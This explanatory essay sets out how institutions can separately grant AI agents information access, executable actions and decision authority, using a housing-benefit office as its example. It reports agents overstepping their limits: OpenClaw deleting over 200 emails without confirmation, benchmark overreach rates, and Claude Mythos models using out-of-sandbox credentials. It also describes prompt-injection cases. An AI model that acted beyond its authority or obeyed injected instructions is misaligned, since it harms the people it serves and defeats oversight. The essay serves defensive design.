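# Separating what an AI agent can know, what it can do, and what it may decide in institutional workflows

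## Three things an institution grants an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and can call software tools. Offices, hospitals, banks and public bodies now use agents to read files, prepare cases and carry out routine steps, often with a person approving the result. Whoever sets up an agent has to decide what information it gets, what it can do in the institution's other systems, and which questions, if any, it may answer on the institution's behalf. One design principle treats these as three separate grants, each of which the institution makes, enforces and changes independently of the others.

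A workflow is the fixed sequence of steps, roles and sign-offs an institution uses to handle a kind of case. A tool call is one request by an agent to another program, such as a request to read a record, send a letter or make a payment. The AI model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into tool calls. Any effect the agent has outside itself comes through those calls. The reviewer is the person who must approve, change or refuse what the agent proposes.

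### An agent in a housing-benefit office

For example, a city office might use an AI agent to process claims for housing benefit, a monthly contribution to the rent of people on low incomes. A tenant sends in a claim form with a lease and some payslips. The agent reads the claim, checks the stated income against income records, drafts the award letter and prepares the payment. A caseworker reviews the result and approves, changes or refuses it. The office sends any award letter and payment only after this review.

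The office is imaginary, but German municipalities have tested agents on this kind of work. Between March and May 2026, Germany's federal digital ministry, the BMDS, ran 20 pilot projects in 19 municipalities, including a housing-benefit project in Nettetal. The OECD's catalogue entry on the programme, *Agentic AI Hub* (2026), says the agents check applications for completeness, request missing documents, analyse documents and prepare proposals for official decisions. The Nettetal pilot was small, with 18 people submitting a complete application online. According to the ministry's results report, *Deutschland kann KI*, the system there still requires a second pair of human eyes, and a human caseworker makes the final decision on each award. None of the 20 pilots let an AI system decide a case or issue an official notice by itself.

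The ministry also sorts the products into three levels of autonomy. Transcription assistants are at the bottom. Agents that plan their own steps within set limits, including Nettetal's, are in the middle. At the top are systems that read from and write to other software entirely on their own and work around their own errors. The ban on deciding cases applied at every level, so a top-level product could act far more freely than Nettetal's but had no more authority to decide. A single scale of autonomy therefore can't show both what an agent can do and what it may decide.

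### Information, actions, authority

Information access (K) covers the records and messages an agent can read, along with what it remembers and can infer from them. In the housing office, K includes the claim form, the attachments, the income records, and perhaps a note the agent kept from the same tenant's claim last year. K has to include inferences because a payslip that shows a deduction for union dues reveals union membership, which the claim form doesn't cover.

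Executable actions, A, are the tool calls that the connected systems will carry out for the agent, regardless of its instructions. If the payment system accepts payments from the agent, then payment is in A, even if the instructions forbid it. Finding out what is in A therefore requires testing the systems rather than reading the instructions.

Decision authority, D, is the set of questions an agent may settle on the institution's behalf without anyone else's approval. Examples range from minor questions, such as whether a claim is complete, to larger ones, such as whether a household is entitled and to how much. D depends on the institution's rules, so inspecting the software will not reveal it. A question is in D only if someone with the power to delegate it has done so.

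K and A meet at one point, when an agent reads a record. The tool call belongs to A, and the information it returns belongs to K. But an agent also receives information without making a call, through messages, attachments and its own memory, so a list of permitted read calls doesn't fully describe K.

Three variants of the housing agent show how far apart the grants can move.

| Variant | K: what it can read | A: what it can execute | D: what it may settle |
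|---|---|---|---|
| Note-writer | Claims, attachments, income records, old case files | Write a note in the case file | Nothing |
| Payer | The payment order | Make a payment | Nothing |
| Small-claims agent | The claim form only | Record a decision in the case file | Entitlement and amount, for awards up to €50 a month |

The note-writer can see everything the office holds but cannot move any money. Its mistakes end up in a note, which a caseworker may or may not believe. The main danger is that it leaks information, which comes from K, so restricting A further would do little to reduce it.

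The payer, by contrast, has access to almost no information, but it can perform the step in the workflow that is hardest to undo. It has no say in who gets the money, because it pays only on a caseworker's order. That order has to be recorded where the payment system can check it. If "pay only on a caseworker's order" is just a sentence in the agent's instructions, the office has given the agent the ability to pay without an order and is relying on it not to.

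The small-claims agent decides on the form alone, without checking the tenant's stated income. An office could reasonably choose this if it judges that fetching and storing everyone's income records costs more than the occasional wrong award of €50. The agent also doesn't make payments. An ordinary payment program runs at night and pays whatever decisions are on file.

An institution can expand any of these grants without changing the other two. If it adds tax files to the note-writer's K, the note-writer still cannot pay anyone. If it raises the small-claims agent's limit to €80, that agent still sees only one form. But separate grants do not guarantee separate effects. A caseworker may simply follow the note-writer's notes, in which case the caseworker has formal authority and the note-writer has real authority.

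### A rule that an auditor can check

The principle comes down to a rule about individual actions. An action runs only if it is in A, and only if the question it settles is in D or someone whose own authority covers that question has approved the action. Write *q*(*x*) for the question that action *x* settles, and D′ for the authority of the person who approved *x*. Then:

*x* runs only if *x* ∈ A, and either *q*(*x*) ∈ D or *q*(*x*) ∈ D′.

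Many actions, such as saving a draft, don't decide anything, and for those the first condition is enough. Two further conditions apply to the grants themselves: no grant implies another, and only a named person can change a grant.

Suppose an auditor checks a payment of €410 made to a tenant last month by an agent with authority up to €50. The payment system accepts payment calls from the agent. But the payment settled whether the tenant was entitled to €410 a month, a question outside D, so there must be an approval on file. The approval on file came from a trainee whose own limit is €300, so the payment broke the rule even though a human approved it. An office that records only whether a human approved each payment would not detect the violation.

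Because the formula omits K, an action can pass both conditions while relying on records the agent should not have read, or on too few records to support any conclusion. K needs a separate check when the agent reads the records.

The condition that no grant implies another is meant to prevent a common problem, in which an agent's permissions expand without a new grant. People may reason that an agent should be allowed to correct errors in income data because it can already see the data, send payments because it already prepares them, or make decisions because it has been right for six months. Each of these might be a good reason for someone to make a new grant, but it does not replace the grant.

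An institution can record the grants in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a World Economic Forum format that Duet (2026) describes in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*. The profile is a single record of the actions an organisation permits an agent, the contexts and conditions for them, and who oversees the agent. The organisation keeps this separate from what the agent is technically able to do. The same agent can work under different profiles in different workflows. That seems right for K, A and D too, because they describe an agent in a job rather than the product a vendor sells. One record can hold all three grants, provided each has its own owner. In the housing office, the data-protection officer might own K, the manager of the payment system A, and the head of benefits D.

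### Barings and least privilege

Banks learned part of this from their own failures. Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or program controls every step of a consequential transaction, and the standard cautionary tale is Barings, a British bank about 230 years old. Nick Leeson traded for Barings in Singapore, and his superiors also let him run the back office there, which records and settles trades. According to The Independent's account of the official inquiry, Leeson falsified the books and nobody in London knew about the losses, which had passed £200 million by the end of 1994, when the bank could still have survived. The losses ran out of control over the next two months, and administrators took charge of the parent company on 26 February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The Board of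 Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) presented the inquiry's findings that July.

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, an essay on handing work to AI agents, Spinellis (2026) points out that the inquiry blamed managers, not delegation itself. The managers had failed to understand the activity they delegated, to separate duties, to set up controls and to act on warnings. Spinellis applies the same lesson to agents and argues that whoever delegates to one should give it only the authority the task needs, and should check and stay accountable for its output.

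Separation of duties divides a transaction between several parties, whereas K, A and D divide up what one party holds. They overlap in the rule's approval clause, which brings in a second person with their own authority when a question falls outside D. But the rule alone would not have stopped someone like Leeson. If the housing office lets one agent settle small claims, pay them and reconcile the accounts at the end of the month, every action is in A and every question is in D. The rule then allows every action, even though the same agent keeps the accounts in which its errors would show. An office therefore has to apply separation of duties earlier, when it decides what to put in A and D.

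Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) credits the name to Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote in 1975 about protecting information in computers. The BMDS lists strict least-privilege management of access rights among the safeguards in its pilots. The rule is a good guide to the size of K and A, but it is much less help with D, because a program with very narrow access can still be the one that decides. For example, the small-claims agent reads only one form and writes only one line, but it decides the award by writing that line.

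### Two current versions of the idea

The book by Darapaneni and colleagues, a preprint from October 2026, is one of two recent works that draw divisions close to these. Its central distinction is between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. In its example, three agents handle citizens' grievances for a state revenue department. One grievance arrives with a scanned attachment containing text, visible to the model but not to a person, stating that the matter is settled and that the department should refund 5,000 rupees and close the file. The agents then process the grievance without any component malfunctioning. The first summarises the attachment faithfully. The second reads the summary, drafts a closure and requests the refund from the third, which has the refund tool.

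Darapaneni and colleagues divide the episode into an output, a decision and an action. The text "process the refund" is the output. A planning component makes the decision when it adopts that text as its next step. The action is a tool call sent with credentials that can move money. Each needs its own control, and in their view a system that passes the model's text straight to the tool has no governance.

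They then split an agent's authority into four sets of permissions. Data access covers which records the agent may read, and inference rights cover what it may work out about a person. Tool rights cover which tools it may use and what range of inputs it may give them. Action rights cover what kinds of effects it may cause, up to what value, and whether those effects can be reversed.

Data access fits within K. Inference rights fit less well, because K includes whatever the agent can infer, with or without permission. For example, the payslip still reveals union membership even if the office forbids the agent to infer it. Tool rights and action rights both fall within A, but separating them is useful because the same letter-sending tool can send a reminder or a refusal.

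None of the four sets is D. A "decision" in the book's sense is an event inside the software, when a planner picks its next step. A housing agent that picks "propose €410" has made a decision in that sense, but it has settled nothing for the city. Darapaneni and colleagues do recognise the institutional difference, contrasting a credit model that scores an applicant with an agent that turns the application down and files the refusal. But they handle it mainly through action rights, and through approval steps that depend on the type and value of the action. This works well when every kind of decision has its own kind of tool call. It does not work well in the housing office, because "record a decision" is the same call for a routine €40 award and for a refusal that the tenant will take to court.

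*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates an agent's capability, role and authority. Capability is everything the agent can technically produce with its model, tools and credentials. Role is the job its instructions assign to it. Authority is what its principal, the person or body it works for, has declared it may do. The authority in force at any given moment may be narrower than what the principal declared. In Shajari's example, an agent with the role of research analyst can write a valid order to a stockbroker even if its authority excludes placing one.

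Role rightly has no counterpart among K, A and D because, as Shajari argues, instructions can steer an agent's behaviour but do not by themselves set an enforceable boundary. Capability is broader than A, since it includes the valid order that the broker's system would reject. Authority combines A and D. Shajari represents it as one structure with eleven components, including permitted actions, value limits, the level of autonomy and the need for human approval. Reading has no division of its own, but it matters to the scheme when it has effects, such as disclosing something.

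The paper comes closest to the rule above in its treatment of single requests. A trading agent has standing permission for orders up to $10,000. When it proposes an $8,000 order, the system still holds it because the compliance department hasn't cleared that particular order.

The two approaches differ in how authority changes over time. Shajari wants authority to shrink automatically when the evidence behind it stops applying, even if neither the policy nor the agent has changed. Suppose the housing office tested its agent on employees with payslips, and then many self-employed tenants apply with profit statements. Under Shajari's scheme, the agent could drop back to making recommendations until someone had tested it on such claims. This is in tension with a rule that only a named person can change a grant. The two could fairly be reconciled by having the named person sign both the upper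 limit and the conditions under which authority drops below it. Shajari's scheme has such a limit, which only an authorised act can raise, but it also lets authority recover automatically below the limit. That is harder to reconcile with D, since an office might well want a signature before an agent goes back to deciding claims.

Neither version has been used much in practice. Shajari's prototype ran trading scenarios against a simulated broker, and Darapaneni and colleagues describe their scheme as a proposal that no standard yet defines.

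### Why ordinary set-ups merge the three

The easiest way to put an agent to work in an office is to let it run under an employee's login. If the housing agent uses a caseworker's account, what it can know (K) includes every file she can open, even closed cases and the claims of people she went to school with. What it can do (A) includes every action her account allows. It also gains her authority to decide (D), because the benefit software attributes everything her account does to her. A payment released from the account is logged under her name and counts as her decision. Approval is no longer a separate check, because the same account can now prepare an award and approve it.

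This arrangement was tolerable when a human was at the keyboard. Shajari observes that an employee who is able and formally permitted to do something may still hold back because the case looks odd or a superior should see it first. Professional duty and the fear of losing their jobs often restrain employees where the access rules do not. Agents lack these restraints. Duet mentions an agent that ran a café in Stockholm as an experiment and ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed.

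Old software makes a borrowed login more tempting. In the German pilots, 55 per cent of the projects needed a connection to existing systems that lacked suitable interfaces, and the BMDS reports that the teams got by with exported PDFs and shared folders. A borrowed login would have been less work. A shared folder is clumsy, but it gives the agent only the files that somebody puts there and no power to write to the benefit system.

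The usual remedy is to give the agent its own identity. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for controlling what agents may access and do, requires first that agents not impersonate users and that the system check each action against both the agent's identity and the authority delegated to it. A separate identity is not enough, however. *AgentCap* (2026) notes that policies based on identity or role commonly grant authority for a whole session, even when the agent needs it for only one task or call. For example, a housing agent with its own account could open any tenant's file all day because one tenant applied that morning.

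*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends permissions tied to the task. Each would specify the resource, the allowed operation, limits on the values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and what approval it needs. Most of these items concern K and A, and engineers have a fair idea how to build them. But the paper says research is still needed on how to represent in software the decisions that nobody may delegate to an agent.

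## What the agent can know

K has four parts: the agent's records, its messages, its memory of earlier cases, and what it can infer by combining them. The office controls some of these much more than others. It decides which records to open to the agent, but anyone who knows the office's email address can send a message. Memory is hard to control because, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their review *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, withdrawing access to a source blocks future reads but does not remove what the workflow has already stored. An office can cancel an agent's right to make payments in a minute, but to shrink K it must also find every note and cached result.

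K does not include what the model learned in training, such as how benefit law works or what a payslip looks like. The office never granted that knowledge and can only remove it by changing the model. K is also separate from how well the model reasons. Because a better reasoner draws more inferences from the same file, the safest reading of "can infer" is what a skilled investigator with ordinary general knowledge could work out from the agent's records, messages and memory. On that reading, a new model doesn't change K, only how much of K the agent uses. An office that sets K by what the current model infers may underestimate what the agent could infer after a software update.

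The distinction matters when the agent makes a mistake. If it misjudges a claim because it never saw the second payslip, the office should look at K. If it saw the payslip but added up the figures wrongly, giving it more records won't help.

### Two harmless records

Suppose a tenant, Ms Keller, leaves her flat in March because her husband is violent, and the city places her in a refuge with a secret address. The refuge collects its post at a charity's office, so her address history lists that office for three months. The charity also gives debt advice and runs a mailbox for homeless people, and most people who use its address have no connection with the refuge. A separate payment record, which contains only dates, shows that the city paid for her housing weekly instead of monthly during those months. The city pays weekly for anyone in short-term accommodation, including families in a hotel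 after a fire.

Suppose 200 people in the city's files have used the charity's address, and 10 of them (5 per cent) were in the refuge. Another list shows 150 people who have had weekly payments, including the same 10 (about 7 per cent). If only 11 people appear on both lists, a person on both has a 10 in 11 chance, about 91 per cent, of having been in the refuge. Neither record alone reveals the placement, but together they come close to proving it. The eleventh person is at risk too, since the agent may treat a wrong guess as a fact.

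An office that approves access one record at a time will miss this, because each approval looks reasonable. The agent might then mention the refuge in a letter to Ms Keller's new landlord, even if no attacker is involved. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer applications, describes leaks in which an agent's output includes more than the task requires. The office can easily avoid the problem here by giving the agent that checks a new claim the current address but not the history, and having a separate program reconcile payment dates.

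Darapaneni and colleagues give a useful reason to treat the inference as new information. They distinguish seven states of information, including collected, retrieved, inferred, remembered and acted upon, and argue that accuracy, legal basis and retention must be considered again at each change of state. The office may therefore have good grounds to hold both of Ms Keller's records but not the conclusion drawn from them.

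### Where information came from and where it goes

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004 and 2009, gives a way to judge such cases. People share information in settings that have their own norms about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. A flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms, even if the information isn't secret. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five features of a flow that, under the theory, must all fit the setting: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is shared.

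Ms Keller gave the city's benefit office her lease, payslips and address history so that it could work out her benefit. Suppose income records contradict the wage on her form, and an investigator from the city's fraud unit asks for her payslips. The claim form warned her that the city checks stated income. The request concerns one person, covers the relevant documents and rests on a specific suspicion, so it plausibly fits the norms under which she applied.

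In another version, the fraud unit takes every benefit file and runs a program that looks for unusual patterns. The sender and recipient are the same as before, but the flow now includes address histories, and the unit no longer needs a suspicion. Three addresses in four months may well count as unusual, so Ms Keller's stay in the refuge could put her on the list. The access rule "the fraud unit may read benefit files" permits both versions, while contextual integrity can distinguish between them.

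The theory can't settle every argument about norms. Some taxpayers will say that screening all claims is a normal condition of receiving public money, and many tenants will disagree. Researchers have taken norms from legislation or measured them in surveys, according to *Privacy Conductor*, but a survey can also find that people are split. Agents make this harder because one instruction may lead them through several services with different norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports an open dispute over whether this difficulty means the theory needs to be revised, supplemented or replaced.

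It is also unwise to let the agent judge which flows fit. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which calls contextual integrity the de facto standard, cites evidence that models' judgments diverge from human norms as the context gets richer, and a benefit file is a rich context. The data-protection officer should write the rules for sharing the file. These rules should be written for kinds of flow rather than for individual documents, since nobody knows in advance which documents an agent will open.

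### Informing and authorising

Information that enters the office can also cause trouble when it is worded as an instruction. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to send a report to a partner organisation's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, but a document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory helps the agent make a choice within its permission, while copying in Bob would require a wider permission. The agent may use the directory entry, but it must not follow the document's instruction unless someone with the power to widen the permission agrees.

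The agent may use a document as a source of information, but not of authorisation. In the housing office, a lease can establish that the rent is €640. If the lease also contains an instruction to skip the income check, the check is still required, whoever wrote the instruction.

Bank details are a harder case because the account number on a claim form determines where the money goes. The authority to pay that account still comes from the office, which has already decided to pay whichever account the claimant names on a signed form. It has made no such decision about landlords' letters, so a letter with a new account number cannot redirect the payment, even if it is genuine. The office's earlier decisions therefore determine what each source may settle. Zhou and Zhang allow for this by saying that a workflow can authorise an agent in advance to follow a manager's task list within set limits.

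Prompt injection happens when an agent fails to make this distinction. Somebody puts an instruction into a letter, web page or attachment, and the agent treats it as though it came from the person it works for. The revenue department's agents did this when they acted on the refund request hidden in a scanned grievance. Language models are prone to this because they take in instructions and documents as a single stream of text. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

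Keeping the distinction doesn't protect the office from lies. A forged payslip only lists an income, as a payslip should, but the income is false. The office still has to check the figure against another source.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control lets a program check where information may go and what it may influence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares ordinary access control to a yes-or-no gate. Once the agent has passed through with a record, the gate no longer restricts how the record is used. Information-flow control labels the record and tracks it from that point on.

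Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that works this way. One kind of label lists the people who may read a piece of data. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read Ms Keller's payment dates, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read her address history. When the agent uses both to write a note, the note inherits both restrictions, so only Ben and Carla may read it. If *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, and *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

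*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

Before the agent sends the note, a program outside the model compares the recipients with *R*(*z*). If Dev is among them, the program blocks the call regardless of the agent's opinion of Dev.

A second kind of label records whether data is trusted. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and the program refuses a consequential action, such as a payment, if untrusted text influenced the choice to take it. This enforces in software the rule that a document can't authorise an action. On its own, this restriction would stop most work in a benefit office, where nearly everything arrives from outside. FIDES therefore lets the agent pass on a tenant's letter without reading it. If the agent needs information from the letter, a second model with no tools can read it and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

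A fixed format limits how much an outsider can insert, but one word may be enough to mislead the agent. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a source may answer only yes or no to whether a confidential draft is approved for release. The office still has to check whether that source has the authority to approve it.

The labels also have a gap that matters for Ms Keller, because under the formula anyone who may read two records may also read what is concluded from combining them. If all 40 caseworkers may read both her address history and her payment dates, then all 40 may read the conclusion that she was in a refuge. To prevent this, someone in the office has to anticipate that particular combination and add a rule for it.

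### What protection costs in finished work

Labels of this kind block harmless work as well as attacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier systems lost up to 30 per cent of task completion on AgentDojo, a standard test that plants malicious instructions in the text an agent reads.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL, in which one model plans from the user's instructions alone while another, without tools, handles the data. Across five models, this separation cut success on multi-step professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test with planted instructions, it reduced the attack success rate from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and to zero when the system also tracked where data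 came from as it passed between agents.

The averages cover models with very different results. Most of the successful attacks were on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any protection, the attacks worked 1.5 per cent of the time on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that an office with a recent model would be giving up finished work for very little benefit if it added protection, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model tested at scale.

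Much of the lost work comes from label creep, the build-up of restrictive labels as data passes from step to step. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks on different arrangements of agents, without running a real model. Arrangements with more direct links between agents did better because sensitive data passed through fewer intermediaries, and keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also helped. No arrangement removed the problem, however, and the researchers conclude that systems also need a controlled way to relax a label. In the housing office, relaxing a label widens K, so it should require the same signature as any other grant.

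Other designs try to attach fewer labels or to find a way around a block. *Sightline* (2026) keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced a result. It removed more of the unnecessary labels than six of the seven methods it was compared with, and let no attack past a rule against acting on untrusted data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports about twice as many completed tasks as CaMeL with its rules switched on, though on only 21 tasks.

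The best result so far comes from *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026). When the system blocks a call, it looks for a permitted route, such as asking an authorised person about that call or reading the risky document in a disposable copy of the conversation that can return only predefined fields. It completed 88 to 90 per cent of 200 simulated office tasks across models, with no successful attacks. Unprotected agents completed 90 to 92.5 per cent of the same tasks, but attacks succeeded in 30 to 39.5 per cent of runs. With one model, completion fell to 35 per cent when the system stopped suggesting permitted routes. However, the office test had only 20 task designs, which were built to exercise this kind of recovery. On a second benchmark, the system completed 64 to 77 per cent of tasks.

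Kolluri and colleagues argue that completed tasks are the wrong measure, because an unprotected agent ought to stop for human approval before every consequential step. They instead counted the tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. Using o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, a basic agent completed 24.3 per cent of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1 per cent, and their own system, which tells the agent about the labels so that it can plan around them, 59.1 per cent. Their argument is fair with regard to security, but a benefit office would save less human review than one might expect from these figures, since its caseworkers also check claims for ordinary mistakes, which labels don't catch.

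### A critic that cannot see the sources

Withholding information from an agent can prevent harm, and it might also improve the work. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, February 2026) describes a writing system that deliberately keeps the source documents from one of its agents. A Composer drafts a text from the sources. A Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. A Critic, which cannot see the sources, then scores the draft out of 100 for clarity, completeness and argument, and the Composer revises until the score reaches 85.

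The Critic has no function for fetching the sources, so it cannot look at them even if instructed to. Waites reasons that a reviewer who knows the evidence exists tends to forgive a draft that fails to present it. A housing office could use the same arrangement for refusal letters. One agent would check the letter against the payslips, and another would see only the letter and judge whether a tenant could follow the reasons.

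Waites ran 474 small writing projects and 69 per cent were completed. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and marked 52 per cent as fabricated, meaning that at least one claim in the document had no support. In the 98 projects that went through full review cycles with scores, the average score rose by about 25 points between the first draft and the last. One assignment, a literature review based on little more than a list of search results, was impossible. The Composer first invented themes, then produced a bare bibliography that scored 28, and finally refused to invent anything and proposed alternatives, which scored 85.

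These results show that the arrangement can run, but not that hiding the sources helped. Waites had no control group and never ran the system with a Critic that could see everything. Waites treats the near-even split between fabricated and supported documents as a sign of real quality control, but a checker that tossed a coin would produce the same split. Waites measured improvement by the Critic's own scores, so the Composer may partly have learned to write what the Critic scores highly. All the agents used models from the Claude 4.5 family, a person supervised throughout, and the system drafted the paper about itself. Waites acknowledges most of this and calls for controlled comparisons.

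The design has a further problem if K includes inferences. The Critic was not supposed to know that the evidence exists. Removing one function closed the direct route to that knowledge but left at least two indirect ones. A draft reaches the Critic only after the Corroborator has passed it, so a Critic that knows the workflow can infer that the evidence exists. The Critic also has a function for listing feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports on the sources.

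### Does withholding information make the work worse?

Often it does, and the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL is evidence of it. Ms Keller's case makes the objection stronger. An agent that doesn't know about the refuge might endanger her by sending a letter to her old flat, where her husband would open it.

The agent can avoid this without knowing about the refuge, however, as long as it knows that it must not write to the old address. The office can put that instruction in the file and leave out the reason. The instruction is itself a hint, but it reveals much less than the placement would, because offices protect addresses for many reasons, including stalking and threats from creditors. Similarly, an agent that has to know whether a household's income is below a limit can ask the income register for a yes or no instead of the full record.

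Zhou and Zhang argue more generally that the access a task needs depends on the plan, and that an agent can often choose between plans that do the job equally well. In their example, one plan processes approved records locally and another sends a larger set to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions even though the task does not. They suggest that the agent look first for an adequate plan within its existing permissions and ask for more only if it finds none.

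A self-employed tenant's income may be impossible to assess without bank statements. The office then has to give the agent access to them or pass the claim to a person. If it would rather accept some wrong awards, as it does with the small-claims agent, it should at least count them.

### Reading is also an action

The other objection is that K can't be separate from A, because reading is an action that can have effects. If the agent asks Ms Keller's employer to confirm her wages, the employer learns that she has applied for benefit. Costa and colleagues note that even a web search can be publicly observable, since it may show up in a website's visitor statistics. Zhou and Zhang treat sending records to an outside service for processing as a disclosure that needs its own permission, whatever the agent gets back.

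This is why the read call itself falls under A, and why one event can need two grants. The office may let the agent know Ms Keller's wages but forbid it to ask her employer, because the tax records contain the same figure. The office should check an outgoing query as it would a letter, considering who will receive it and what it tells them. For some tools, the timing of this check matters. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a single tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient. A system that checks only what the agent has read so far would allow the call, since the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. Their system works out in advance which label the call would produce and blocks it before the read.

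A query can reveal information even if it contains nothing confidential. FIDES stops direct flows of labelled data, but Costa and colleagues concede that someone who can watch the sequence of calls may still learn from the agent's choices. If the agent contacts a victim-support service about only one tenant in a hundred, the contact itself reveals something about that tenant. For simple lookups, the office can download the whole directory every night and have the agent search the local copy, so the service never learns which tenant the agent was looking up.

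## What the agent can do

A call is in A if the office's systems will carry it out for the housing agent. That depends on the tool, its arguments, the credentials behind the call, and any limits on number, total or time. Suppose a tool in the payment system releases payments, given a claim number, an amount and a bank account. One agent can use it for any amount and any account, and another only for amounts up to €500 and only to the account on the claim form. They have the same tool, but the second agent's A is far smaller. The same call may also succeed under a team leader's login but fail under the agent's own account.

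If an agent can run any program it writes, it can do nearly everything its credentials permit, so withholding other tools does little to limit it. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a Google study of permission rules for agents, disabled a tool of this kind for every agent before testing. An agent's abilities can also grow without anyone deciding that they should. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments, and they want every added or altered tool to require new approval.

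### Skill and instructions

A model's skill is what it could do with the right tool. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials. For example, a model with no connection to the payment system can't make a payment however skilled it is, while a weak model with that system's credentials can send a month's rent to the wrong people.

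Instructions influence which calls the model proposes, but not which calls the payment system accepts.

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email, deleted more than 200 messages from the main inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to confirm with her first. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had tried the agent on a small test inbox before using it on her much larger real one. According to *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026), the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when the software shortens a long working history so that it still fits into the model.

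Yue also couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduced her post with a screenshot in which she asks the agent what it is doing while it runs commands to delete mail in bulk. Her messages were further instructions, and they constrained the agent no more than her first one had. She had to run to the agent's computer. An office needs a way to revoke an agent's permissions that doesn't depend on the agent reading a message.

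If the mail system had allowed the agent to label messages but not delete them, the compaction would have been harmless. Yue could not have learned from the pilot on the small inbox that she needed this restriction, because the instruction worked there.

### How often models overstep

Instructions do affect whether an agent stays within its task. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on coding agents, describes a test in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when its prompt stated the authorised scope. Without that statement, the rate of unrequested actions rose to 17.1 per cent. The housing office should therefore tell its agent what it is authorised to do.

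An institution shouldn't expect an agent always to obey the limits it is given. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues built 286 tasks from documented cases of overreach, meaning actions beyond the task an agent was given. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and the agent posts her code on a public forum. The forbidden actions were left technically possible, so only the agent's own restraint could prevent them. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent depending on the model and the software around it. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed the average. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary work pressures (23.5 per cent) than under malicious instructions (17.6 per cent), so keeping attackers out would not solve the problem.

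*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates of overreach, between 43 and 61 per cent for the most capable of the 13 models tested. Each of its 648 tasks includes a tempting shortcut, and the paper describes the result as a stress test rather than an estimate of ordinary use. Most of the overreach consisted of reading too much data, which is a problem of K. The weaker models overstepped less, but partly because they got less done. The agents rarely had to overstep, since at least one run succeeded without doing so on 86 per cent of the tasks analysed.

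Newer models can overstep their limits much less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside that environment in 3.1 per cent of them, against 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the environment, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in an office. Output from Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also included suspicions of being tested more often than output from other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes the two models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

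For an institution, the difference between versions matters as much as the low figure. An office that relies on its agent's restraint gets a different level of protection each time the supplier changes the model, even if the instructions stay the same.

Training a model to use only the authority its task needs also helps. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model this way and cut the rate at which it used more authority than it needed from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent. If that lower rate held for each claim, an office handling 1,000 claims a month would still have about eight such errors in that time. Tu and Tu conclude that training does not replace permission gates.

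### A gate between the agent and the tool

A gate is a program, separate from the model, that receives each tool call before the tool does. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot do this job, because a model complies only with some probability and leaves no record of a decision about the rules. In the housing office, a gate would handle a proposed payment as follows:

1. The agent proposes to release €410 for claim 2291 to a particular account.
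2. The gate establishes which agent is calling and for which task.
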